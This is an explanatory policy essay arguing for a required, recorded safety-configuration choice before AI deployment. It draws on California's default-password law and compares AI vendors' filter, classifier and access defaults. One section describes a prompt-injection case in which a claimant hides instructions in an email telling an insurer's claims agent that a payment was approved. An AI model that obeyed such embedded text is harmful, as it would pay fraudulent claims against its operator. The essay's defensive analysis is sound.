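# Requiring a Safety-Configuration Choice Before Powerful AI Is Deployed

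## What would a required safety choice be?

A required safety choice is a rule that bars an organisation from using a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system until someone there has chosen its safety settings and recorded the choice. Those settings govern, for example, whether the system may send money, which websites it can reach and when it must wait for a person's approval. The rule leaves much of the decision about settings to the organisation.

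No single proposal sets this rule out in full, and it has no agreed name. Its parts are scattered across security law for household devices, policy papers on AI, the access controls of cloud computing companies, and statutes that place duties on businesses using AI. The clearest legal precedent concerns passwords on web cameras.

### Who chooses, and what they choose

A developer trains an AI model and offers access to it. A deployer uses the model in its own product or work, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. OpenAI is the developer of the model behind ChatGPT, and Snap is the deployer that uses it through the API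 to run My AI. A teenager typing to My AI deals only with Snap. A company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own website. The think tank calls that a first-party deployment and Snap's a third-party one.

Policy writers increasingly treat model developers and application deployers as separate targets for regulation. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the legal research institute LawAI, gives each its own stage, with end users further along. The split matters for a required safety choice because the developer knows what the model can do and builds most of the controls, but only the deployer knows what job the model will be used for.

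The safety configuration is the set of controls on what a deployed system may do. Some are guardrails, which are filters or rule sets, separate from the model, that screen its inputs and outputs. Others limit what the system can access and act on, and these matter more when the system is an agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as email, code or payments.

An insurance company might buy access to a developer's model and set it up as a claims agent. The agent would read customers' claims from an email inbox, compare each claim with the policy, and be able to issue payments. Its safety configuration would include the filters on incoming and outgoing email, the tools the agent may use, the parts of the internet it can reach, the logs of its actions and the staff who read them, the payments that must wait for a human claims handler, and the means of shutting the agent down. Anyone can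 write to the claims inbox, so some messages will come from people who want money they are not owed. Somebody at the insurer ought to think about the payment setting before the agent goes live, but whether anybody is required to is a separate question.

### The password precedent

Makers of internet-connected devices used to ship whole product lines with the same username and password, sometimes "admin" for both. An attacker who knew that login could try it on every unit they found online. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, spread automatically in this way to around 300,000 devices.

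The California Legislature responded with *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), or SB 327, which took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires manufacturers of connected devices to include "reasonable" security features that suit the device's function and the information it handles. The bill does not define "reasonable", but for devices that people can log in to from outside the local network, it lists two arrangements that count as reasonable.

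One option is a factory password that differs on every unit. The buyer of such a camera finds the password on a label and types it in without deciding anything. The other option is a setup step in which the user must generate a new means of authentication (a way of proving that she has the right to use the device) before she first gets access. This kind of camera arrives with no working password and shows no picture until the buyer creates one.

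The law allows default passwords as long as no two units share one, and it accepts either the label on the camera or the compulsory setup step. Journalists and bloggers often describe it more strictly, as a ban on default passwords. Bruce Schneier did so in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* (2024), where he also wrote that California was, as far as he knew, the first jurisdiction with such a ban.

The law requires little of manufacturers after first access. They need not stop a user from having full control of the device, including the freedom to alter its software, and they have no duty concerning unaffiliated software that the user adds. The law firm King & Spalding, writing before the governor signed the bill, read this as relieving manufacturers of any need to check that owners keep using the security features. The bill also sets no standard for the password itself, and Decipher, a security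 news site, noted that companies could still let users pick bad passwords. The state attorney general and city, county and district attorneys enforce the law. Consumers cannot sue under it, and it specifies no penalties.

The California Legislature's amendment, *Assembly Bill No. 2392* (2022), kept both password arrangements and added a third way to comply, a security label that a product earns through outside testing, inspection or certification. Consumer Reports, the consumer testing organisation, opposed the amendment with an objection that also applied to the original law. Its *CR opposes, unless it is amended, CA 2392* (2022) argues that a password is only one element of reasonable security, and that supplying one should not be enough to satisfy the statute. An AI rule could fail in the same way if it named one setting and deployers treated that setting as the whole of safety.

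### What happened to the passwords

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of SB 327 itself. Christopher Bellman and Paul van Oorschot, in *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020), judged California's requirement fairly easy to implement and adequate against attacks that rely on default passwords. That was an expert opinion from the law's first months, with no count of devices behind it. (IoT is the "Internet of Things", the trade's name for connected gadgets.)

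The nearest measurement is a European study, *Time Will Tell* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026), which used a consumer association's test results for 428 cameras, printers and smart speakers released from 2014 to 2024 by 23 manufacturers. Security and privacy ratings fell for printers and showed no trend for cameras or speakers. Only three manufacturers improved over time. Two of the six printer makers put no default password on the control page of any model, one put a password on every model, and three did so on only some models.

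This is discouraging, but it is only weak evidence against the Californian rule. Each rating combines the results of 60 or more tests, so better passwords might not noticeably change the total. The researchers did not test for a change at January 2020. The password provision of SB 327 also may not cover a control page that only computers on the same local network can open.

Britain adopted a similar but stricter rule requiring passwords to be unique and hard to guess. Shortly before it took effect, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a survey of manufacturers, *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024). Of 33 firms, 17 said that all their products already met the password requirement. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found 32 that complied at least partly. The survey reached fewer than a tenth of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list,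 and some firms declined for fear of exposing their failings, so the true share could well be lower. Even if about half did comply, that is a modest share four years after California's law took effect.

More recent evidence looks better. Van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, in *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), examined six bestselling devices bought in the Netherlands and found no shared factory password on any of them. An HP printer had a PIN unique to the unit, printed on a label inside the cartridge door. A TP-Link camera had no factory password to change. It paired with the owner's online account during setup, and a separate login for local video stayed off unless the owner enabled it. Those two products come close to California's two arrangements. But the study covered only six devices and had no earlier comparison, so it cannot show why shared passwords were missing, and by then manufacturers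 faced British and European rules as well as Californian ones. Firmer evidence may eventually come from Britain, where *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* (UK Government, 2023), in force since 29 April 2024, require ministers to publish a first review within five years.

### Four designs

The camera examples illustrate most of the distinctions that an AI rule needs. A silent default is the setting that applies when the deployer specifies nothing. A safe default is a silent default set to the protective option, which the deployer may be free to change. In a forced choice, no option is preselected, and nothing works until the deployer picks one. A fixed mandate imposes the protection and offers no choice.

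| Design | If the user or deployer does nothing | Can they weaken the protection? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | The system runs on the preset, protective or not | Often, if the preset is protective at all | A factory password that every unit shares |
| Safe default with opt-out | The system runs with the protection on | Yes, by taking a step | A unique factory password that the owner may change |
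| Forced choice | The system does not run | Yes, down to any minimum the rule sets | A password the owner must create before first use |
| Fixed mandate | The system runs with the protection on | No | Chatbot filters that users cannot alter |

The last example comes from the Center for American Progress's February 2024 report *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level for Everyone*, which said developers' own chatbots had abuse filters that users could not modify.

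Each option would handle approval of the insurer's payments differently. With a silent default, the agent might pay claims without human approval from the first day because nobody had looked for the setting. A safe default would send every payment to a claims handler until someone at the insurer turned approval off. Under a forced choice, the developer's system would not run the agent until the insurer had specified which payments need approval. A fixed mandate would require approval of every payment, even a four-dollar refund.

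A safe default and a forced choice can leave the insurer with the same settings. But only a forced choice requires someone to decide, and the main argument for requiring a choice depends on that difference. The two are easy to confuse in practice. A setup form with the recommended box already ticked is still a default, even if the user has to click "continue" several times.

A rule can also treat each setting differently. For the insurer, a sensible rule might fix some protections, such as logging every payment, and require a choice only where reasonable businesses could want different things.

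A study by Van Harten and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about leaving anything to the user. They gave 28 people the standard government advice to change a device's default password and watched them try. In 50 of 84 attempts, participants reached the password for an online account, which protects the account but not the device, and in 49 of those 50 they thought they had finished. The researchers favour secure defaults, so that users don't have to do the task at all. But their participants were following general advice on a printed card, whereas a device that will not start until its owner sets the right password at least shows the owner the right screen.

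### The five parts of a forced-choice rule

A workable rule must specify who has to choose, which settings they choose, what options they have, what gets recorded, and what they cannot do until they have chosen. SB 327 covers most of these on a small scale, and its gaps show where an AI rule would need more.

SB 327 covers any object sold in California that can connect to the internet and has an internet or Bluetooth address, apart from some that federal rules already govern. The manufacturer has the legal duty, even when the user makes the choice. An AI rule could divide the work similarly. The developer or the cloud company would build an access gate, a technical or legal check that refuses access until the deployer has made the required choice. "Powerful" is hard to define in such a rule because it could refer to the model's abilities or to what the finished system can do, and these can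 differ. A moderately capable model with authority to pay claims may need the rule more than a highly capable one that only summarises documents. Open-weight models raise a different difficulty. Anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's servers, so there is no supplier at the point of use to operate a gate.

California's law concerns one setting, while the insurer has at least six groups of settings, and a developer could split each group into dozens of switches. Every setting on the compulsory list takes up the deployer's time and attention. Any setting left off the list returns to a silent default, and for the insurer the worst one to leave off would be the payment tool.

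The options need a floor, a minimum protection that no choice can switch off. SB 327 sets a very low one, since the user must create a new means of authentication but can use a weak password. For payments, the insurer might choose between requiring approval for every payment, requiring it only above a set amount, or checking a sample after payment. The floor might be a log of all payments and a working way to stop the agent. Drafters would also have to decide whether to allow "no human approval" as an option. If they do, the rule does not directly protect anyone from an insurer that selects it, and is useful only if people choose differently when they must select that option openly and under somebody's name.

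SB 327 doesn't require anyone to record that the camera's owner set a password. The British regulations do require a manufacturer to keep its statement of compliance for ten years, or for the product's stated support period if that is longer, but the statement covers the manufacturer's own compliance and doesn't record a customer's decision. An AI rule would need a configuration record showing what the deployer chose, who chose it, when, for which system and why.

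The rule must also specify what is withheld until the customer chooses. SB 327 withholds first access to the device, which is simple because a camera has a single point of access. The insurer's developer could withhold the whole API, only the payment tool, or only use on live claims. Withholding the whole API seems like a mistake, because the insurer's engineers would have to choose the agent's settings before they could find out how it behaves. Withholding only live payments would let them test it with dummy claims first. The Californian rule also applies only once. An agent may get a new model or tool a month after launch, and settings chosen for the old version may not suit the new one, so an AI rule would need to state which changes require a new choice.

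### Proposals for AI so far

The Center for American Progress made an early proposal in this area, though not for a forced choice. Its February 2024 report argued that developers protected people on their own websites and asked very little of the third parties who built on their models. In a follow-up later that year, Anastasia Dodd and Megan Shahi reviewed the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. None of the six had made the changes the think tank recommended, according to its press release, *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*.

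Dodd and Shahi found that safeguards in third-party deployments were optional "in practice, if not in theory". All six developers had safety tools such as input and output filters, and at least three provided them free, but deployers could generally turn the filters off or never turn them on. Usage policies set rules for deployers, though outsiders could see little of how developers enforced them. The exception was Microsoft, which required deployers to get approval before weakening abuse monitoring on its Azure OpenAI service. Applicants gave details of their organisation, its size and its industry on a form that listed seven narrow uses for which Microsoft might agree.

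The report named four priorities: a way for end users to report problems to the developer, content safety tools, standard transparency reports, and better documentation for deployers. For the safety tools, the Center for American Progress asked that filters be on by default and that developers require them. These requests are hard to reconcile, because a default that deployers may not change is a mandate. If developers required the filters, it would hardly matter that they were on by default. Perhaps the think tank meant something like Microsoft's practice, in which filters are on for everyone and only a few customers are allowed to turn them off.

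Either way, a deployer who did nothing would get a working system with filters, whereas under forced choice it would get no system. The think tank's proposal also leaves no record of what the deployer considered, because the deployer has nothing to decide unless it wants an exemption. The filters target harmful chatbot output, such as the hate speech and bomb instructions discussed in the 2024 report, and would not stop the insurer's agent from paying a politely worded false claim. Tool permissions and human approval would have to be required separately.

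Much of the more recent argument over binding rules concerns an earlier stage, before a model is released. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had called for "more serious and binding regulation". The same dispute involved an executive order from President Trump that provided for voluntary government access to models before release. Tests at that stage can establish what a model is capable of, but they cannot determine how an insurer will set the payment limit months later.

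Among newer proposals, LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* is the closest in structure. It would have Congress name certain high-risk areas of government work and prohibit specified kinds of AI there by default. To lift the prohibition, the president would have to submit a detailed plan describing the particular system, its planned guardrails, and its permitted and forbidden uses, and Congress would have to approve it. Like a forced-choice rule, the proposal defines what it covers, requires a written configuration, and bars deployment until that document exists. It goes further by requiring another body to consent to the deployer's decision. It is also much narrower, because it applies only to the executive branch, so the insurer could still switch on its agent without choosing anything.

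## What happens today if a deployer chooses nothing?

In late 2026, a deployer that leaves every safety setting alone usually still gets a working system. Its protections depend on the supplier and sometimes on the model. Google leaves its adjustable content filters off by default, while Microsoft turns its main ones on. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their most permissive configurations for customers they have vetted. The closest thing to a forced choice is in the business version of ChatGPT, where the GPT-6 Astra model is unavailable until an administrator enables it.

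### Content filters

Google's *Safety settings* guide describes five filters that deployers can adjust when their software uses Gemini models through the Gemini API. The filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety filters. Each filter has four thresholds. "Block most" stops content with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, "block some" stops medium and high, "block few" stops only high, and "off" stops nothing. When a filter blocks content, the deployer's software receives an error message instead of an answer.

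The deployer sets the filters by including a list of categories and their thresholds in its request. Any category missing from the list gets the default, which is off for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. If the insurer sent its claims to Gemini 3.8 Flash without a list, none of the five filters would run.

Google attributes this default to "the model's inherent safety" and advises deployers to change it only if their application consistently needs something else. The argument has some force, because a model trained to refuse a request for bomb instructions can refuse it with no filter running. But the guide gives no test results to support the claim. Google claims only that the model's ordinary behaviour suits most applications, and nobody there has considered whether it suits the insurer's.

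Some protections stay on whatever the deployer does. The Gemini API always blocks certain "core harms", such as content that endangers children. For customers who use Gemini through Google's cloud platform instead, Google's *Safety and content filters* lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information.

The Gemini API's thresholds block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability score, although many people would consider the second more severe. A deployer that picks "block few" to stop only the worst material will instead stop the material most likely to be unsafe, and may let through severe content that the filter rates as less likely to be unsafe.

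The cloud platform's API, by contrast, scores content separately for probability and severity, and by default it blocks when either score reaches the threshold. The settings form on the platform's website uses probability alone. So the same threshold produces a different filter depending on whether an engineer sets it on the form or in code.

Even a careful reader could get the default wrong. Google lists "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but further down the same page, in the instructions for writing a request by hand, it still labels "block medium and above" as the default. That label is presumably left over from older models. If so, a deployer that had never set the filters would have lost them when it upgraded, without deciding to. The "off" setting also returns no safety scores, so the deployer's logs wouldn't show what the filters might have caught.

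Microsoft has made the opposite decision about similar filters on Foundry, the Azure cloud platform where it sells access to OpenAI's models. According to *Configure content filters*, Microsoft's guide to the older version of Foundry, the filters by default block violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium or high severity, both in what users type and in what the model writes. Any customer can make the filters stricter, or relax them to block only high-severity content. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or to use a mode that labels harmful content without blocking it.

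The instructions for the newer version, in a copy from June 2026, describe the same arrangement. Microsoft now bundles the filters into guardrails, and deployers cannot edit the default guardrail. To change anything, someone with a senior role on the account must create a separate guardrail and assign it to a model or agent. If the deployer later removes that guardrail, the model goes back to Microsoft's default.

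This is a safe default with an opt-out. If nobody at the insurer opens the settings page, it protects the insurer more than Google's arrangement does. Microsoft sensibly advises customers to start with strict settings and relax them after testing, but a customer can ignore this advice and still launch.

### Instructions hidden in a claim

The insurer has less reason to worry about hate speech than about the claims it receives. A dishonest claimant could include a paragraph telling the agent that a manager has already approved the payment. Microsoft sells a filter that looks for malicious instructions outsiders have placed in documents the system reads, but lists it as off by default.

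The companion filter, which looks for jailbreaks typed by the user, is on by default. These two defaults suit a chatbot, where the most likely attacker is the user. They are a poor fit for the claims agent, because its users are the insurer's own staff and attacks would arrive by email.

According to Microsoft's newer instructions, the insurer's engineers also have to put markers around the text of each email so that the filter can distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. If an administrator switches the filter on but nobody adds the markers, the filter could provide little or no protection.

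Two other filters the insurer might want are also off. One looks for personal information in the model's answers, such as another customer's address. The other checks whether an answer is supported by the source material, which could catch a letter citing a clause that isn't in the policy. Microsoft still listed both as previews in the older guide, which may be why it left them off. The filter for hidden instructions was already a finished product.

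### Protections that only the supplier can lift

In 2024 the Center for American Progress described a Microsoft form on which customers could apply to weaken the Azure safeguards. But according to a December 2025 copy of the older Foundry guide, only "managed customers" can apply to turn the content filters off, and it is not currently possible to become one.

Andy Bell, who works at a Scottish startup that handles sensitive material, ran into this rule. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, reported that the company had already relaxed its filters as far as it could without approval. A filter still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless. The startup applied for modified guardrails, and Microsoft turned it down, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". This is one customer's account, but it fits Microsoft's own documentation. It suggests that an approval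 step can depend more on the customer's commercial status than on the quality of its reason for wanting a change. (What such false alarms cost deployers is a separate question.)

Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against some copyright claims, also discourages them from switching filters off. Customers can still do so, but for certain uses they must keep particular filters on to retain this protection.

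Anthropic offers the same underlying model as separate products with different safeguards. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lifts the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned another version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

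A deployer with no special approval gets Fable and has no setting to switch it to Mythos. This would hardly matter to a car or home insurer, but a health insurer might notice it more, because Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier broad and sends most biology requests to the older model.

Anthropic has kept this structure since. Its *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes them as "two configurations" of one model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when the two were released in September. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a newer version, again for vetted organisations. Vetting now applies to more ordinary models too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, offers three tiers of access across Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and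 customers still have to turn the access on after Anthropic approves them.

Anthropic also removed deployers' choice over monitoring. With Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety, for example to detect attacks spread across many requests. This is a fixed mandate, in the terms used earlier. Customers evidently disliked it, since Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* names data retention among the complaints the next release was meant to address.

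OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a programme that reduces a model's refusals for people doing authorised security work. It has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). It also gives access to models trained specially for security work.

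The difference between the tiers is large. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's own test on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. Part of that gap comes from GPT-5.6-Cyber's extra training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards alone.

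Organisations that apply may have to describe their security capabilities and the defensive work they want to do. OpenAI may also ask which account they'll use and request information to verify them. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval, and approved customers aren't allowed to use Daybreak in anything that serves their own customers. The insurer's security team could therefore apply for Daybreak, but the claims agent could not run on it.

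Approval takes effect only after an owner of the organisation's API account enables Daybreak for a particular project. OpenAI doesn't accept the account's default project. Approval covers only the named people or services, project, model and product.

### When a request omits the setting

Even after vetting, the treatment of a request can still depend on one line of code. Software that calls OpenAI's models through its Responses API can include the parameter access_programs.cyber, set to "daybreak_blue", "daybreak_red" or "standard". The "standard" value keeps the ordinary refusals in place.

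Programmers often leave out optional parameters. On OpenAI's older models, a request without the Daybreak parameter got the highest Daybreak tier available to the customer. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI began rolling out in October 2026, omitting it leaves the standard safeguards on. OpenAI recommends setting the parameter explicitly for predictable behaviour.

The older rule was a permissive silent default, but it applied only in projects where an owner had enabled Daybreak. The new rule is a safe default. If an approved security team never set the parameter, the same code would get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but ordinary refusals on Terra. That change would surprise the team, but it is safer than the opposite change, which a Gemini customer would have seen if its filters disappeared in an upgrade. Neither customer would have changed any safety setting.

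A forced choice would be technically simple here. OpenAI could reject any request from a Daybreak project that lacked the parameter, so the programmer would have to pick one of the three values before anything ran. On Azure, a request can name a guardrail to override the one on the deployment, and Microsoft already returns an error if the named guardrail doesn't exist. A request that names none runs under the deployment's guardrail.

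Choosing nothing has a different effect on Anthropic's API, where the deployer has to set up the fallback from Fable to another model. The simplest method in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is to name a second model in the request. If the deployer doesn't, and a classifier declines the request, the software gets an empty answer marked as a refusal, with the category that triggered it.

The protection still works, but the insurer's software may mishandle the result. Anthropic sends the refusal with the code for a successful request, whereas Google reports a blocked request as an error. A program that checks only for errors could treat the empty answer as a completed claim review. By choosing nothing, the deployer would then have caused a fault in its own process, even though the model had revealed nothing dangerous.

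### Switching on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most capable model and the first to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety framework. Business administrators had to switch it on by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the announcement for business customers, states that enterprise access is off by default at launch.

Several details make Astra harder to enable by accident. In the company and university versions of ChatGPT, a workspace owner can enable it for everyone or for particular roles. If a workspace had already opted in to early access for new models, that setting does not carry over to Astra. Access also does not turn on automatically after two weeks, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. OpenAI also left GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol off by default when it previewed them to these customers.

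This resembles the camera with the compulsory setup step, because the model does not run until someone acts. But the administrator has to decide only who may use Astra. No one has to decide which websites it can visit or which actions need approval, and those settings stay as they were. The administrator is also under less pressure to decide than the camera's owner was, because a workspace without Astra still has other models.

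An administrator who turns Astra off for a claims team may find that some of the team can still use it, because a member can hold several roles and keeps access if any of them allows it. OpenAI provides a test page that shows each member's actual access.

OpenAI doesn't treat every launch this way. When it brought GPT-6 to the ordinary chat window in October, it applied each workspace's existing setting for GPT-6 Sol to the new model, so workspaces that had allowed Sol could receive GPT-6 without a fresh decision. ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses connected business applications and a web browser, has been on for members of these workspaces since July unless an administrator turns it off, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. An agent that can act in company systems may need a deliberate decision at least as much as a better model does.

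### Permissions and sandboxes for agents

An agent's permission mode determines which of its actions need a person's approval first. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach, even if a person approves more access. Coding agents need both because they run commands on real computers, where a mistaken command can delete files or send them elsewhere.

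Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that such controls matter more than a model's own guardrails. He wants customers to be able to see what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach, and he stressed that these limits belong to the customer's infrastructure. Illumio sells products for dividing up networks, so he has an interest in this view, but his point still applies to the insurer, whose main risk is the payment tool.

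In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the supplier sets some of these controls and the customer sets others. OpenAI runs each cloud task in its own isolated workspace. Since September 2026, administrators of the desktop version have been able to list the websites and applications the agent may use, restrict uploads and downloads, and control how long a user's approval of a site lasts. OpenAI notes that allowing a site doesn't remove the other approval prompts, but people may accept those prompts without reading them.

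OpenAI reports some evidence that approval steps help. On its internal test of computer use, which includes risks such as deleting data or exposing confidential information, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and adding confirmation and automated review improved both models further. OpenAI does not say how large that further improvement was, so the result supports having the controls but does not show how much a deployer loses by leaving them unset.

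The defaults for individual actions are more cautious than the default for ChatGPT Work as a whole. Tasks that start automatically when an outside event occurs, such as the arrival of a new Gmail message, are off until an administrator allows them. Such tasks are close to the insurer's design. A plugin that sends text messages from a Mac asks the user by default to approve the wording and recipients. The insurer would want the same check on payments.

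Payment approval is the setting that matters most to the insurer, but it may not come ready-made. A company that builds its own agent through an API usually writes the payment tool itself. The model returns a request to use the tool, and the company's software carries it out. Unless the insurer's engineers add an approval step, the agent makes payments without approval.

Since September, OpenAI has kept an audit log of changes that administrators make to Codex policies through the settings page, which authorised administrators can read. The log is useful after an accident, but it records nothing if a deployer never changes a policy.

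### The defaults compared

If a deployer chooses nothing, Astra and the automatic tasks stay off until someone acts, while the other settings let the product run. Suppliers ask for a reason only when a customer wants them to lift a protection, if they ask at all.

| Product | Setting | Result of silence | Who may loosen it | Is a reason recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, version 2.5 and later | Five content filters | Off, though a few fixed protections remain | The filters are already off; nobody can lift the fixed protections | No, the request holds only categories and thresholds |
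| Microsoft Azure | Filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm | On for medium and high severity | Any customer, down to high severity only; approved managed customers can turn them off | Only in an application to turn them off |
| Microsoft Azure | Filter for instructions hidden in documents | Off | Already off | No |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | Classifiers for cybersecurity and biology | The customer gets Fable, with the classifiers on | Anthropic, after vetting the customer | In Anthropic's vetting, if anywhere |
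| OpenAI Daybreak, models before GPT-6.1 Terra | Cybersecurity parameter | The highest tier available to the customer | OpenAI approves the customer, then an account owner enables the project | The application may ask for the intended use; the request gives only a tier |
| OpenAI Daybreak, GPT-6.1 Terra | Cybersecurity parameter | Standard safeguards | A programmer in an enabled project, if OpenAI has approved the customer for Red | As above |
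| ChatGPT Enterprise, GPT-6 Astra | Access to the model | The model is unavailable | A workspace owner | OpenAI's instructions mention none |
| ChatGPT Work | Access to the agent | On for members | Already on; administrators can restrict it | OpenAI's instructions mention none |
| ChatGPT Work | Tasks that outside events start | Off | An administrator | OpenAI's instructions mention none |
| An agent the deployer builds through an API | Approval of payments | No approval step unless the deployer writes one | The deployer | Only if the deployer keeps its own record |

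## Why require a choice instead of setting a safe default?

Suppliers could fix the weakest of these defaults without asking deployers anything. Google could turn its content filters back on, and Microsoft could turn on its filter for hidden instructions. Requiring every deployer to choose is more trouble, so anyone who proposes it has to explain what it adds.

The argument for requiring a choice has four premises. Deployers need different settings, so no single default suits them all. Many deployers keep whatever default they get, even if it suits them badly. A deployer that has to choose will pay attention to the setting. And if the choice is recorded under someone's name, that person has a reason to choose carefully.

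### How strong are the premises?

Deployers' needs differ more for some settings than for others. An insurer that handles thousands of small travel claims could reasonably let its agent pay anything under $200 without approval. One that covers factories might want a person to approve every payment. It is much harder to think of a good reason for an insurer to run an agent that nobody can shut down.

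There is good evidence that people stick with defaults. *Framing the Default*, a psychology paper, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) in which defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, large enough to matter in practice. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that the median employee in American workplace pensions typically takes more than two years to leave a default savings rate of 2% or 3%.

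*Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* lists several reasons people keep a default: the effort of deciding, the belief that the default is a recommendation, and reluctance to lose the option they already have. The second reason could matter a good deal for AI, because a deployer that finds a filter off may conclude that the supplier thinks it unnecessary. But much of this research concerns individuals and households. A company with engineers and a legal department may be less likely to keep a default, though this may not be true of a ten-person startup.

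The premise about attention is partly true by design, since a deployer can't get past the screen without doing something. Milder prompts may achieve very little. Carroll and colleagues studied a survey that asked employees outside their company's pension plan about their saving. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3% joined within four months, compared with 3.7% of the 1,380 who didn't answer. But a deployer can answer a compulsory screen without thinking, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

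Making someone answerable for the configuration is the weakest reason to require a choice instead of setting a safe default. A supplier that sets a safe default could also record who weakens it. Requiring a choice adds only the names of people who kept the recommended setting, and they usually have the least to explain.

A record of the customer's choice can also wrongly shift blame from the manufacturer to the customer. In their 2023 guidance *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies abroad criticise manufacturers that respond to a breach by pointing out that the customer had not enabled a security feature. A signed configuration record would make that excuse more convincing, however a court eventually ruled on it.

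### A model of putting things off

Carroll and colleagues also built a mathematical model of when requiring a choice is better than setting a default. They used it to interpret what happened at a company that made new employees state whether they would join the pension plan. They call this an "active decision", which is another term for a forced choice.

In the model, a new employee starts on a default savings rate that may not suit her. Each period she stays there, she loses κ × (ideal rate − default rate)², where κ is a constant that sets the scale, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. Leaving the default takes time, and the burden of doing so varies at random because she is busier in some weeks than in others. In each period she can accept the current burden and move to her ideal rate for good, or she can wait, take the loss and face a new burden next period.

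She might sensibly wait because acting may become easier later. She might also wait because of present bias, a tendency to give immediate burdens too much weight. The model represents this bias with a number, β, that multiplies everything in the future. An employee with a β of 1 has no present bias, while one with a β of one third treats all future burdens as a third of their size. Either employee acts only when the current burden falls below some cutoff, and a lower β means a lower cutoff and a longer wait.

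A rearrangement of the authors' equation gives her expected total cost, T, when nobody compels her:

T = a + g(1 − p)/p

Here p is the chance that she acts in any one period, a is her average cost when she acts, and g is her loss for each period on the default. She waits (1 − p)/p periods on average. If she has to choose at the start, she incurs the average cost of acting because she can't wait for a period when the cost is low.

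Suppose the cost of acting is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 1.75, a range that Carroll and colleagues use in their graphs, and that each period on the default costs an employee 0.25. Compulsion then costs her 1.00 on average. An employee without present bias does better if left alone. She has about a 58% chance of acting in each period, and her total cost averages 0.87. An employee with a β of one third has a 20% chance of acting in each period, so she waits four periods on average. Waiting costs her 1.00 and acting costs 0.40, for a total of 1.40, so compulsion would save her 0.40.

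The planner must pick one arrangement for everybody without knowing each person's ideal rate. Carroll and colleagues prove that if employees have any present bias, the best arrangement is always one of three. A centre default is in the middle of the range of ideal rates. An offset default is towards one end, so that people with ideal rates far from it opt out immediately, while people with ideal rates near it can take their time. An active decision requires everyone to choose. Carroll and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a default so bad that everyone opts out at once, and a claims agent that won't run is such a default.

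Which arrangement is best depends on how much people procrastinate and how widely their ideal rates vary:

| Present bias | Ideal rates are similar | Ideal rates vary widely |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Centre default | Offset default |
| Moderate | Centre default | Active decision |
| Strong | Active decision | Active decision |

So it isn't enough to show that deployers have different needs to justify requiring a choice. If they procrastinate only a little, the model supports an offset default, and a safe default is much like one because it sits at the strict end of the range. Deployers will change it quickly if it seriously obstructs them, and can leave it alone if it barely inconveniences them. A permissive default doesn't prompt deployers to change it, because they may notice no loss until something goes wrong.

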